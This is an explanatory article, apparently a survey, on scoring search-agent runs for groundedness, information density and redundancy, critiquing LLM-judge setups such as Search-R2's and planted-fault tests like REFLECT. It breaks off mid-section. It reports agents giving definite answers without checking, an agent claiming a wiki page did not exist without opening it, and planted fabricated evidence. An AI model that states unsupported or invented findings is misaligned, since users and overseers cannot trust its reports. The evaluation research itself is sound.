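# Scoring how search agents work: groundedness, information density and redundant searches

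## Search agents, their trajectories and the qualities scored

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by issuing search queries, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Such agents suit questions whose answers are spread across several documents or that concern things missing from the model's training data. Most evaluations score only the final answer. Newer work also scores the steps that led to it: whether what the agent found supports its claims, whether its searches returned useful information, and whether it searched again for information it already had.

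### The loop and its record

The usual design goes back to *ReAct* (2022), in which Yao, Zhao and colleagues prompted a language model to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is free text in which the model plans or assesses its progress, and it changes nothing outside the model. The model sends an action to an outside tool, and the observation is what the tool returns. Their tool was a deliberately crude interface to Wikipedia with three commands: fetch the first five sentences of a named page, find the next sentence on that page containing a given string, and finish with an answer.

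*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to run this loop. The model writes its reasoning between one pair of markers. When it lacks some knowledge, it writes a query between a second pair. The surrounding program detects the query's closing marker, sends the query to a search engine and pastes the results into the text between a third pair. The model then carries on writing with those results in its context. The loop ends when the model writes an answer between a fourth pair or uses up a fixed budget of actions.

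A search agent's trajectory, or run, is the record of its reasoning, queries, retrieved results and final answer, in order. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from older systems by who controls the searching. In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides in advance when the system retrieves. An agent chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so a wasted search in its trajectory reflects a choice it made.

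This example run is invented, including the library, people and places. The agent has to find out which river flows through the birthplace of the Orrin Library's architect.

| Search | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | who designed the Orrin Library | a page naming the architect, Ada Venn |
| 2 | Orrin Library architect name | the same page |
| 3 | Ada Venn architect | a page on architecture awards, no help with the question |
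| 4 | Ada Venn place of birth | a page giving the birthplace as Halmouth |

The agent then writes, without a fifth search, that the river Tarrow flows through Halmouth, and answers "the Tarrow". That is correct.

### Grading the final answer

Final-answer accuracy is the share of questions whose final answer matches the gold answer, the reference answer that comes with the question. The easiest way to check is exact match, which compares the two strings. Jin and colleagues used it to reward their model in training. But exact match also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. When Yao and colleagues read a sample of failed ReAct runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, they found that 29% had failed for this reason.

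Many benchmarks therefore use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 830 hard web questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, uses gpt-4.1 as its judge. The judge receives the question, the agent's response and the gold answer, extracts the final answer from the response, and decides whether it means the same as the gold answer. *ContextBudget* (2026) follows the same protocol with a different model as judge. Two judges running the same prompt differed by less than 1%. Their agreement doesn't show that they were correct, but matching a short answer to a gold answer is a narrow task, and probably the most reliable use of an LLM judge in this field. Graders differ between studies. *DAGent* (2026) replaced the near-exact string matching of GAIA, another benchmark, with a short prompt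 asking whether two answers are equivalent, so its GAIA scores may not be comparable with older ones.

The judge depends heavily on having the gold answer. In a case from *GroundEval* (2026), two frontier models scored an agent's prose reply 0.90 and 0.85 after seeing only the question and the reply, without the gold answer or the record of the run. The reply was fluent and cited plausible documents, but it was wrong. The agent had never opened the one document that would have refuted it, and the judges had no way to find that out.

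### What accuracy leaves out

The Orrin Library run scores 1 for accuracy. A run in which the agent found all three facts with one search each would also score 1, as would a run in which it guessed the answer correctly.

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, measured lucky answers in a small artificial setting. The model, Qwen3-32B, saw a table of five candidates with one entry missing. It was told that missing means unknown, and it could make one call to look the entry up. In 64 cases where the missing entry could change the answer, the model gave an unsupported definite answer 21 times. Eleven of those were right by accident and ten were wrong. The model therefore got 54 of the 64 cases right, but only 43 of its answers had support. Bronder paired every visible table with two hidden completions, one that made the answer right and one that made it wrong, so the near-even split comes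 from the design and doesn't show how often unsupported answers are right on real questions. How often a model answers without checking also depends on the model. In a separate experiment, a Gemma 4 model looked the entry up all 512 times.

When search agents answer real questions correctly without support, the more likely source is parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its training without searching. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a generator of synthetic documents whose truth they controlled. When every document was false, gpt-5-mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and all twelve systems in the study managed at least 10%. Accuracy fell almost to zero on BrowseComp-Plus. The systems showed the same pattern when they had no search tool, and Rousseau and colleagues concluded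 that nobody should evaluate search agents on HotpotQA without a no-search baseline.

*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) faced the same problem when choosing a model to write answers from other agents' evidence. Without any retrieval, DeepSeek matched the gold answer exactly on 36.65% of 3,869 questions and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. The study chose Qwen3-32B, reasoning that its correct answers would depend on the evidence. But Qwen3-32B could still answer nearly one in five questions without evidence, so a correct answer does not prove that it used the evidence. A citation does not prove this either, because the model may have attached a source to something it already knew, as Tang and colleagues point out.

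Accuracy also doesn't measure how much an agent searches. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 results, gpt-4.1 reached 35.4% accuracy with 8.7 searches per question, while gpt-oss-20B reached 34.6% with 23.9 searches per question using the same retriever.

### Groundedness, information density and redundancy

Groundedness is how well the text an agent retrieved supports the claims in its run. A scorer splits the run into claims and checks each one against that text. The invented run makes three claims: Venn designed the library, Venn was born in Halmouth, and the Tarrow flows through Halmouth. Searches 1 and 4 support the first two and nothing supports the third, so groundedness is 2 out of 3.

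The criteria in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) allow reasonable inference when judging whether a document supports a claim. For example, a document reporting vaccine efficacy above 90% supports the claim that the vaccine was highly effective. A claim counts as unsupported if the document contradicts it or lacks the details needed to verify it. The label therefore covers both claims that lack evidence, like the one about the Tarrow, and claims that state the opposite of what a page contains, which is a worse fault.

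Information density is the share of retrieved material, or of searches, that helped answer the question. The invented run scores 2 out of 4 when counted by searches, but would score far lower when counted by sentences, because a long page may hold only one sentence that matters. The scorer must also decide what counts as helping. *PrimeSeeker* (2026) grades evidence as weak (on topic, but it barely reduces uncertainty), useful (it makes a better next query possible) or decisive (it identifies something the chain of reasoning requires, or verifies the answer). On that scale, searches 1 and 4 returned decisive evidence, and the awards page was weak at best. Search 2 is harder to grade because its page names the architect, so a labeller who looked at each result in isolation would call it useful and report 3 out of 4.

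Search redundancy is defined in two ways. One definition counts a search as redundant if it repeats earlier queries or results, which applies only to search 2 (1 in 4). The other counts any search the agent did not need, which adds search 3 (2 in 4). In this run, redundancy under the second definition is the complement of information density, so reporting both adds nothing. Redundancy under the first definition can't always be worked out from information density, because a search can waste effort without repeating anything, as search 3 did.

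"Not needed" can also mean that the model already knew the answer. Over-search is searching for what the agent could already answer, and under-search is failing to search when the agent's own answer is wrong. These measures can conflict with groundedness. A fifth search to confirm the river would have raised groundedness to 3 out of 3, but it would have been over-search because the agent already had the river right. Anyone who combines the scores into one number has to decide whether groundedness or avoiding over-search matters more.

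### Supported claims and true claims

A claim is grounded if the retrieved text supports it, whether or not it is true. The Tarrow claim is true but unsupported. If the page from search 4 had given the wrong town, the birthplace claim would have been supported but false. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) also notes that an answer can be faithful to a retrieved passage that is incorrect.

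The all-false condition in *DeepStress* separates groundedness from correctness. An agent that believed its documents would be well grounded but wrong, and the agents that answered correctly did so without any accurate evidence for the fact in question. The value of a high groundedness score therefore depends on the quality of the collection the agent searched.

A report's conclusion can be off even when every claim in it has support. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) cites earlier findings that some research reports conflict with the broader scientific evidence even though each of their citations holds up. It describes how this can happen when an early document favours one side. The agent issues similar queries, opens more results that agree, and stops before it meets any counterevidence. Checking claims against the retrieved pages will not catch this, because the agent never retrieved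 the documents that would have changed the conclusion.

### Where the measures came from

All three ideas are older than today's search agents. Groundedness comes from research on attribution. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed that a statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". This allows some inference. A paragraph giving George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968 supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether statements were factual and left the quality of the source to other measures, so a statement can be attributable by their definition and still be false.

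Two years later Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, automated the check for retrieval-augmented generation, the simpler set-up in which a system retrieves passages and then writes an answer from them. A language model breaks the answer into statements and decides whether the retrieved text supports each one. Faithfulness is then

F = supported statements / all statements.

They also defined context relevance, an early form of information density:

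CR = sentences needed to answer the question / all retrieved sentences.

Es and colleagues tested their metrics on pairs of answers or passages, using a test set built from 50 Wikipedia pages. The metrics agreed with human annotators about which of the two was better 95% of the time for faithfulness and 70% for context relevance. The faithfulness result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because one answer in each pair came from a model that had not seen the passage. The context relevance result is weak, since choosing at random would give 50% agreement. The model they used, an early ChatGPT, often struggled to pick out the crucial sentences, especially from long passages.

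Redundancy has the longest history. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues trace it to Goffman, who recognised in 1964 that a document's relevance depends on the documents that come before it (*Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, 2008). Carbonell and Goldstein turned the idea into a ranking rule, maximal marginal relevance, which favours results that match the query and differ from those already listed (*The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, 1998). Zhang, Callan and Minka argued for modelling relevance and redundancy separately and tested five measures of redundancy (*Novelty and Redundancy Detection in Adaptive Filtering*). In the TREC novelty track, a shared evaluation that ran from 2002 to 2004, systems had to find sentences that were both relevant and new. Soboroff and Harman report that people doing this task tended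 to select small blocks of consecutive sentences, while the systems of the time marked many passages (*Novelty Detection*, 2005).

To quantify repetition, Clarke and colleagues broke a user's need into "nuggets", typically single facts. They relied on relevance judgments, which are human labels that record which documents bear on a question. In this case, the labels record which nuggets each document contains. A nugget's value is multiplied by (1 − α) for every earlier document that contained it, where α lies between 0 and 1 and allows for labelling errors. At α = 0.5, a second sighting is worth half as much as the first and a third is worth a quarter. At α = 1, a repeat is worth nothing, which is how the count of 2 useful searches in 4 treats search 2. These measures dealt with a single ranked list, so they did not need to handle an agent that writes many queries and can happen to get new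 results by rewording an old one.

### Judges, labels and agreement

A person, a program or an LLM judge can score a run. People and LLM judges usually work from a rubric, a written list of qualities, each with a scale. Search-R2, a method for training search agents, came with such a rubric. Holistic judging scores the whole run at once, and step-level judging scores one step at a time. Developers can also use these scores in training as a process reward, in addition to the reward for a correct answer.

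Whoever does the scoring, a second scorer may disagree, and raw agreement is a poor guide to how much. Suppose two labellers each mark nine searches in ten as useful, at random. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without having looked at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If those two labellers agreed on 85% of searches, kappa would be 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, which is barely better than chance. The correction for chance is largest when one label dominates. When labels are more balanced, kappa is closer to the raw agreement rate. For example, when annotators checked a sample of 50 documents from *DeepStress*, they agreed 93.8% of the time on whether a document looked trustworthy, for a kappa of 0.86, and 81.2% of the time on whether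 its claims were correct, for a kappa of 0.64.

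## Scoring whole runs with a language model and a rubric

An LLM judge can score all these qualities together when given the whole run and a rubric. *Search-R2* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare two search agents. Its appendix contains the judge's prompt and the results for every quality, which makes the paper a good case for examining what such scores depend on.

Both agents ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The older one, Search-R1, was trained with Jin and colleagues' method, which rewards correct answers. For Search-R2, He and colleagues added a training step in which the model uses a different prompt to review its own draft run. If the draft looks flawed, the model picks the earliest bad step, cuts the run there and rewrites the rest. They also added a bonus for useful searches, so their rubric partly scores what they had trained Search-R2 to do. Search-R2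 answered an average of 50.8% of questions correctly across seven question sets, compared with 45.6% for Search-R1. He and colleagues used the rubric to find out whether Search-R2 also searched better.

### The six qualities and the result

Three of the question sets (NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA) contain general questions, and the other four (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Musique and Bamboogle) contain questions that need several facts. He and colleagues randomly sampled 100 questions from each set and paired the two agents' runs on each question, which gave them 700 pairs. Their judge, GPT-5.1, received the question and both runs in one prompt. It scored each run 0 (poor), 1 (acceptable) or 2 (strong) on each of six qualities. Search-R2 won on a quality if its run scored higher, lost if its run scored lower, and tied if the scores were equal.

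The wins and losses below are averages per 100 pairs, and the ties are the remainder.

| Quality | What earns a high score | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence groundedness | Retrieved information supports the key claims and intermediate conclusions | 19.3 | 2.4 | 78.3 |
| Information density | Most of what the agent retrieves helps to solve the task | 36.4 | 6.3 | 57.3 |
| Non-redundancy efficiency | The agent avoids repeated or unnecessary queries | 32.0 | 4.7 | 63.3 |
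| Query timing quality | The agent searches at the right moments, with precise queries | 14.1 | 0.9 | 85.0 |
| Trajectory coherence | Early hypotheses, evidence and conclusions stay consistent | 31.3 | 4.4 | 64.3 |
| Uncertainty handling | The agent acknowledges gaps, looks for more evidence or hedges | 8.9 | 1.7 | 89.4 |

Search-R2 came out ahead in 41 of the 42 comparisons, which covered six qualities on each of seven question sets. The exception was uncertainty handling on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it won no pairs and lost five. Luck can't explain the overall pattern. On groundedness, for example, the judge picked a winner in 152 of the 700 pairs and chose Search-R2 in 135 of them, which would almost never happen if both systems were equally likely to win.

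Search-R2's advantage varies a good deal between question sets. On groundedness, it won 27 pairs and lost none on TriviaQA, but won only eight and lost six on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Five of the seven sets account for 120 of its 135 groundedness wins. On query timing, it won 30 pairs and lost none on Musique, but won no more than 17 on any other set. He and colleagues don't discuss why.

### What the ties hide

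He et al. left ties out of their chart to make it easier to read, but a tie was the most common result for every quality. Search-R2 won 89% of the comparisons that weren't ties on groundedness, 85% on density and 87% on non-redundancy. When ties are counted, it scored higher on groundedness in only about one pair in five.

A tie means that both runs received the same rating, but with three levels, tied runs can still differ a lot. Suppose a second agent answered the Orrin Library question without repeating its first query. A judge might rate both runs acceptable on non-redundancy, which is a tie, or rate the first acceptable and the second strong, which is a win for the second. A run with ten repeated queries might also lose to the second run by one level, and that would count as one win too.

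It is hard to tell from these counts how large the improvement was, because a win can mean 1 against 0, 2 against 1, or 2 against 0. If every density win was by one level and every loss by two, Search-R2's average score was 0.24 higher than Search-R1's. If every win was by two levels and every loss by one, it was 0.67 higher. The same calculation for groundedness gives a range from 0.14 to 0.36. These ranges are wide for a 0-to-2 scale, and they assume the judge's scores are correct.

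The win and loss counts also don't show whether either agent was any good. Suppose the judge used only two neighbouring levels for groundedness and the two agents' scores were independent. The reported result, 19.3 wins to 2.4 losses, would follow if 97% of Search-R2's runs and 80% of Search-R1's reached the higher level, but also if only 20% and 3% did. The same result could therefore come from two mostly well-grounded agents or two mostly ungrounded ones. The average scores would settle this, but He and colleagues report only wins and losses.

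### Coarse scales and real ties

The scale itself can account for some of the ties. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Format is the Filter* that on a scale with K levels, two outputs drawn at random from the same pool will tie at least 1/K of the time, and more often if the scores bunch on a few levels. For three levels the minimum is one third. The Search-R2 comparison produced far more ties than that, so either the judge put most runs on the same level or it tended to give both runs on a question the same score.

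Gondara and colleagues had three judges score 15,406 chat answers using five scoring formats. Two random answers tied 50–58% of the time when the judge could only accept or reject, 24–30% on a scale of 1 to 5, and 10–14% on a scale of 0 to 100. The format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie rates, and the choice of judge for less than 1%. So replacing GPT-5.1 with another judge would probably not have removed many ties, but a scale with more levels might have.

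Adding levels to a scale helps less than their number suggests, because judges don't use them evenly. On the scale of 0 to 100, Gondara and colleagues' judges mostly gave multiples of five, and the scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a judge that used only about 20 different values and gave identical scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, it almost always picked one, and its choices contained information that was missing from the separate scores.

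Much of the bunching happens near the top. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored pairs of responses in which one was already known to be preferred. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and higher or equal in 92.6%, so about 42% of pairs were tied. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges compress the scale when they score essays. If GPT-5.1 did the same, many of the groundedness ties are pairs of 2s, where the judge had no higher score to give the better run.

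One argument for coarse scales is that judges agree on them more often. *PersistBench* (2026) tried scales of five to ten points on 30 samples with three judges. All three gave the same score 40% of the time on the five-point scale and 13% of the time on the ten-point scale. This is partly because fewer options make chance agreement more likely. The spread of the scores relative to the length of the scale differed much less (0.073 against 0.088). *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales and found the closest match between judges and people on a scale of 0 to 5. Five or six levels look like a reasonable compromise, since three seems too few for two agents as similar as these.

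Some of the ties must be real, because Search-R1 and Search-R2 were so similar. They had the same underlying model, search engine and questions, and the search engine returned three passages per query. He and colleagues also capped Search-R2's training runs at four turns, which leaves little room for repetition. Two runs with one search each can't differ much on non-redundancy, whatever the scale. Ties are also more common between closely matched systems when people do the judging. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. People declared a tie in 11.4% of votes for a typical pair of chatbots and 21.1% for a closely matched pair. Without the individual scores, nobody outside the project can tell how many of the ties came from similar runs and how many from the rubric.

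### The judge's instructions

He and colleagues define the six qualities in their appendix, but the prompt they print there gives only labels, such as "information_density" and "non_redundancy_efficiency". The judge, GPT-5.1, had to infer what the labels meant. Density could refer to searches, to retrieved text or to how concisely the agent wrote. The definitions in the table above therefore describe what He and colleagues wanted to measure, which may not be what GPT-5.1 scored.

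Leaving out the definitions doesn't necessarily make a judge less accurate. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), short keyword prompts generally worked better than long guidelines when models scored essays one trait at a time, though long descriptions often worked better for a single overall score. But the researchers in that study could check the models' scores against human ones. He et al. report no comparable check, so without definitions it is unclear what a win on density means.

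In the prompt, He and colleagues also told the judge to score each run independently, but to give the better run a higher score even when the difference is slight and both runs are acceptable. These instructions conflict when two runs each deserve a 1 and one is slightly tidier, because the judge has to raise one to 2 or lower the other to 0. The same run could therefore get a different score if it were paired with a different run. He and colleagues didn't publish average scores, but this problem would have made them hard to interpret.

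It also inflates small differences. The smallest difference the judge can record is one level, which is half the length of the scale. A judge that follows the instruction about slight differences will often score one run a full level higher than another because of one clumsy query.

The wording of that instruction favours run A, because it covers the case where "A is slightly better than B" but not the reverse. A person would assume that the rule works both ways, and another line in the prompt describes A and B as only labels. GPT-5.1 may well have applied the rule both ways, but if it applied the sentence literally, run A would have won close cases where run B, with the same lead, would have tied.

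He and colleagues also discouraged ties by telling the judge to avoid identical scores unless the runs were "truly indistinguishable" on that quality, but more than half of the pairs tied on every quality. Either most of the runs were very close, or the instruction had little effect on the judge's scores. If it did have an effect, a neutral prompt would have produced more ties and fewer wins for both agents.

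A judge pressed to separate near-equal runs may choose on something other than quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built 100 pairs of answers to HotpotQA questions, so close in quality that human annotators mostly called them ties. One answer in each pair was slightly more generic but carried source labels and other citation-like decoration. GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 50.5% of the time under a plain prompt and never under stricter prompts.

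But prompts that encourage ties can hide real differences between answers. In another 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but the decorated one left out or weakened a necessary step in the evidence, which is a real fault in groundedness. In 91 of those pairs, two annotators agreed that the complete answer was better. Under the strictest prompt, which required ties, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time. Verdicts under most of Zhao and colleagues' less extreme prompts reflected far more of the real differences. The number of ties, and so the number of wins, depends heavily on a sentence or two of instructions.

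*Beyond the Name* (2026) found something similar when models compared résumés. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of nine models tied on at least 94% of pairs. When they forced a choice, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. The prompt used by He and colleagues falls between the two, since it permits ties but discourages them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that two OpenAI judges regularly picked winners between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale when the same judges rated them separately.

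### Outcome without a gold answer

After giving the six scores, the judge had to name an overall winner, mainly by the quality of the outcome and, if the outcomes were similar, by the quality of the process. The prompt contains no gold answer and forbids outside knowledge, so the judge could only assess whether an answer looked right given the run that produced it. The judges in *GroundEval* also lacked a gold answer, and they scored a wrong reply highly. He and colleagues gave the gold answer to the smaller judge that they used for the training bonus, but chose to leave it out of this prompt.

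Asking for an overall winner could have affected the six scores, even though the paper doesn't report how often each agent won. The written instructions say to score first and choose a winner afterwards, but the required output format puts the winner first, followed by a confidence figure, the six scores and then the reasons. A language model produces text in order, so unless GPT-5.1 had already settled the scores in its reasoning, it named a winner based mainly on outcome and then wrote scores that could simply match that choice. Putting the scores first in the format would have avoided this.

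Psychologists call this sort of spillover a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for it in essay scoring by measuring how strongly a judge's scores on different traits correlated beyond what the essays themselves explained. The average correlation was 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. The paper leaves open whether that is worse than in trained human raters, because the answer depended on how the comparison was calibrated.

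The Search-R2 results hint at a halo effect, where the judge may have mostly scored its general impression of a run instead of each quality separately. Density, non-redundancy and coherence have very similar win counts on several question sets: 37, 35 and 35 on NQ; 28, 28 and 29 on TriviaQA; and 35, 32 and 32 on PopQA. But the counts could also be similar because the qualities overlap. A repeated search lowers the density and non-redundancy scores for the same reason, and it might make a run look less coherent.

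Search-R2 also tended to win more often on density where its accuracy advantage was larger. It won most often on Bamboogle (46 pairs) and HotpotQA (40), where its advantage was largest, at 11.4 and 6.6 percentage points, and least often on TriviaQA (28), where it was smallest, at 2.9 points. Convincing answers may have raised the process scores, or better searching may have led to better answers, as He and colleagues hoped. Seven question sets are too few to tell which. Scoring only the pairs in which both agents gave the gold answer would help separate the two explanations, because neither agent would be more accurate, but He and colleagues don't report this comparison.

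### Checks on the judge

He and colleagues report no test with the two runs in swapped order, no repeated judging and no comparison with human scores. They also don't say which agent's run was A. *Search-R2* later became a poster at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, and its abstract there doesn't mention the judge or any check on it.

The order of the runs matters most for the direction of the result, but He and colleagues don't report how they chose it. LLM judges often favour a position, and Gondara and colleagues found that the favoured position differs between judges. If Search-R2 was always run A, the one-sided instruction and any preference for the first run may have given it extra wins. If it was always run B, the instruction worked against it, and its real advantage may be larger than the table suggests. If the letters were assigned at random, these effects would mostly cancel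 out over 700 pairs, and we could be much more confident in the direction.

The usual remedy is to ask the judge about each pair twice, once in each order, and keep a preference only if both verdicts agree. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) does this and picks a side at random when the verdicts disagree. In a study that counts ties, recording a disagreement as a tie would make more sense. Either way, the Search-R2 comparison would have needed 1,400 judge calls instead of 700, which is little computation compared with training a 32-billion-parameter model.

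Repeated judging matters less here, because random changes in verdict would produce wins for both agents and couldn't turn an even contest into the 255 wins and 44 losses recorded for density. Yagubyan's judges changed their verdict in 13.6% of repeats on average, so the verdict on any single pair in the Search-R2 comparison could easily have been different. Repeats would mainly make the results for individual question sets more reliable, especially the small ones, such as the eight wins and six losses for groundedness on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A reworded prompt would be a more informative test, since Yagubyan found that a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

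The lack of a human check is the most serious gap, because neither swapping nor repeating can show whether the judge scored the intended quality. The judge gave the two runs different groundedness scores in only 152 pairs, few enough for two people to read in full. Without knowing which agent produced which run, they could mark the run whose claims had better support in the retrieved passages, then compare their choices with the judge's. They would also need to read some of the 548 ties, since a judge that overlooks unsupported claims would give both runs the same score.

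## Testing judges with planted faults

He and colleagues never compared their judge with human readers. Another way to check a judge is to plant one known fault in a copy of a run and see whether the judge scores the original higher. Nobody has to decide which run is better, because the researcher deliberately made one worse. In the Orrin Library example, the researcher could start with a run that found each fact with one search and add a second search for the architect's name. A judge that can score redundancy should then give a lower score. Software engineers have long checked their tests this way, by inserting bugs into a program to see how many the tests catch.

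### How REFLECT plants a fault

Wang, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, applied this method to research agents, which search at length and then write a report. They took runs and reports from existing agents, picked one step or passage in each, and had a language model rewrite only that part to contain one of 17 types of fault. This produced 140 pairs with a fault in the reasoning, 132 with a fault in tool use, and 200 with a fault in the final report. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise checked that each edited version had the intended fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit hadn't introduced another major fault. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.86).

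One of the faults, "execution stagnation", is a form of search redundancy. In the original version of one example, an agent looking for dark matter results already has findings from the XENONnT experiment, so it searches for those from another experiment, PandaX-4T. In the edited version, it searches for XENONnT again. Another fault, "evidence fabrication", damages groundedness. In one example, the editor inserted a claim that a Congressional Budget Office study had found that over 60% of taxpayers miscalculate their marginal tax rate, although the agent had retrieved no such study.

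The original runs aren't perfect. The researchers checked each one only for the fault they were about to plant, and only at the place where they planted it. Any other weaknesses appear in both versions, so they shouldn't favour either, but they may make the planted fault harder to notice.

### What the accuracies mean

Fourteen models served as judges. In the main test, each judge read a whole run or report and scored it on several qualities from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged those scores. The judge scored the two versions in each pair separately and was correct only if the original's average was strictly higher.

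| Planted fault | Pairs | Best judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, all faults | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Reasoning, repeated searching | 29 | GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-mini | 48.3% |
| Reasoning, invented or omitted evidence | 71 | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0% |
| Tool use, all faults | 132 | GPT-5.3-codex | 54.5% |
| Tool use, claims the sources don't support | 54 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.9% |
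| Tool use, wrong tool | 11 | GPT-5.4 | 90.9% |
| Report, all faults | 200 | GPT-5.3-codex | 47.5% |

A tie counts as a miss, so a judge that can't tell the two versions apart can score anywhere from 0%, if it always ties, to about 50%, if it guesses and never ties. Figures below 50% are therefore not necessarily worse than chance. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on the 140 reasoning pairs. Preferring the faulty version every time would have required telling the two apart, so it almost certainly gave both versions the same score in most pairs.

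This makes the middling results hard to interpret. A judge that tied on a fifth of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 40%, better than GPT-5.4's 37.1% on reasoning faults, without detecting anything. To rule this out, we would need to know how often each judge scored the faulty version higher, which an accuracy figure doesn't include.

A tie can also be a reasonable verdict. One planted fault in a report changes "admits" to "admit", a grammatical error hardly worth a point out of five. Another swaps two citation numbers. A judge could detect either fault and still give both versions the same score, since it wasn't asked to list faults. The low accuracies therefore show that these scores are too insensitive to rely on for small differences between runs, but not that the judges would miss the same faults if asked to look for them.

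Some edits are also easier to spot than real faults. The invented tax study splits the phrase "U.S. federal taxes", leaving a broken sentence on either side. A judge could mark that version down for its grammar without checking whether the study exists.

### Whole runs and single steps

Judges did much better when they scored only the edited step or passage. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% with holistic judging to 55.7% with step-level judging, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. On reports, GPT-5.4 rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9%. Even Qwen3-32B, which had scored 0% on whole runs, reached 21.4%.

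Part of this gain comes from telling the judge where to look. The step-level prompt contains the earlier steps and one candidate for the next step, which is the one the editor may have changed. In normal use, nobody knows which step is faulty, so the judge has to score them all. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judges' critiques of agents, is closer to normal use. Its judges examine every model call in a run, with only the information the agent had at that point.

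Scoring every step gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, it will flag at least one step in about 31% of runs that contain 12 sound steps. REFLECT compares two versions of a single step, so its results don't measure this effect. Some of the gain may come from the change of rubric, since the judge scored whole runs on coherence, factual alignment, information density and synthesis, but scored steps on relevance, quality and contribution.

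Step-level judging worked especially well on repeated searches because the judge could see the earlier steps and compare the new query with them. Holistic judging did better on some faults that depend on the purpose of the whole task, such as "shallow reflection", where the agent summarises its results without noticing what is missing. It also did better on reports that gradually drift off topic while each sentence seems plausible. A thorough evaluation would need both kinds of judging.

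Rubrics improved every model's judging of reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, rising from 23.2% on report passages with a single overall score to 56.9% with a rubric. On trajectories, the effect was mixed. GPT-5.4 improved from 22.9% to 37.1% on whole runs, but Qwen3-32B fell from 34.3% to 21.4% on single steps. The researchers suggest that weaker judges struggle to assess several qualities separately while following a long run. Averaging several scores also produces more possible values than a single score from 1 to 10, so some of the improvement on reports could come from fewer ties. Asking the judge to reason before scoring helped mainly when a strong model judged reports.

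The researchers also tested whether a judge could pick the original from among four to seven faulty versions. Accuracy dropped, most of all for trajectories. Some drop was inevitable because the original now had to outscore every alternative instead of one. If a judge had an independent 55% chance of getting each pair right, it would put the original above four alternatives only 9% of the time. The real figure should be higher, since the comparisons all share the original's score and so aren't independent. Still, picking the highest-scoring of several runs requires a much better judge than you would expect from the pair accuracies.

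### Judges that see only the answer

A judge can only detect a fault that affects the text it reads. *GroundEval*, the source of the wrong reply that two judges scored 0.90 and 0.85, illustrates this with a fault that wasn't planted. The agent never opened a page on a company's internal Confluence wiki, yet concluded that the page didn't exist. One judge praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date", although the judge's only evidence of this check was the agent's own statement.

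The benchmark's own program scored the answer 0 after comparing it with a stored record showing that the page existed. The paper's abstract wrongly presents this zero as the result of checking the log. The program scored the log 0.273 because the agent had done some of the required checking. With the log weighted at 70%, the combined score was 0.191. This is a single case, and it doesn't test a judge that can read the log.

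Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested that directly. His simulated customer-support desk has a scripted agent that always follows the written procedure. To plant a fault, a program changes one step and runs the edited calls again, so the tool results match what the faulty agent did. REFLECT's editor left the surrounding steps and results unchanged. Mohammadi made 50 copies of each of six faults and added 100 clean runs. He then measured

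Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

He calls this paired discrimination. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags faulty and clean runs equally often.

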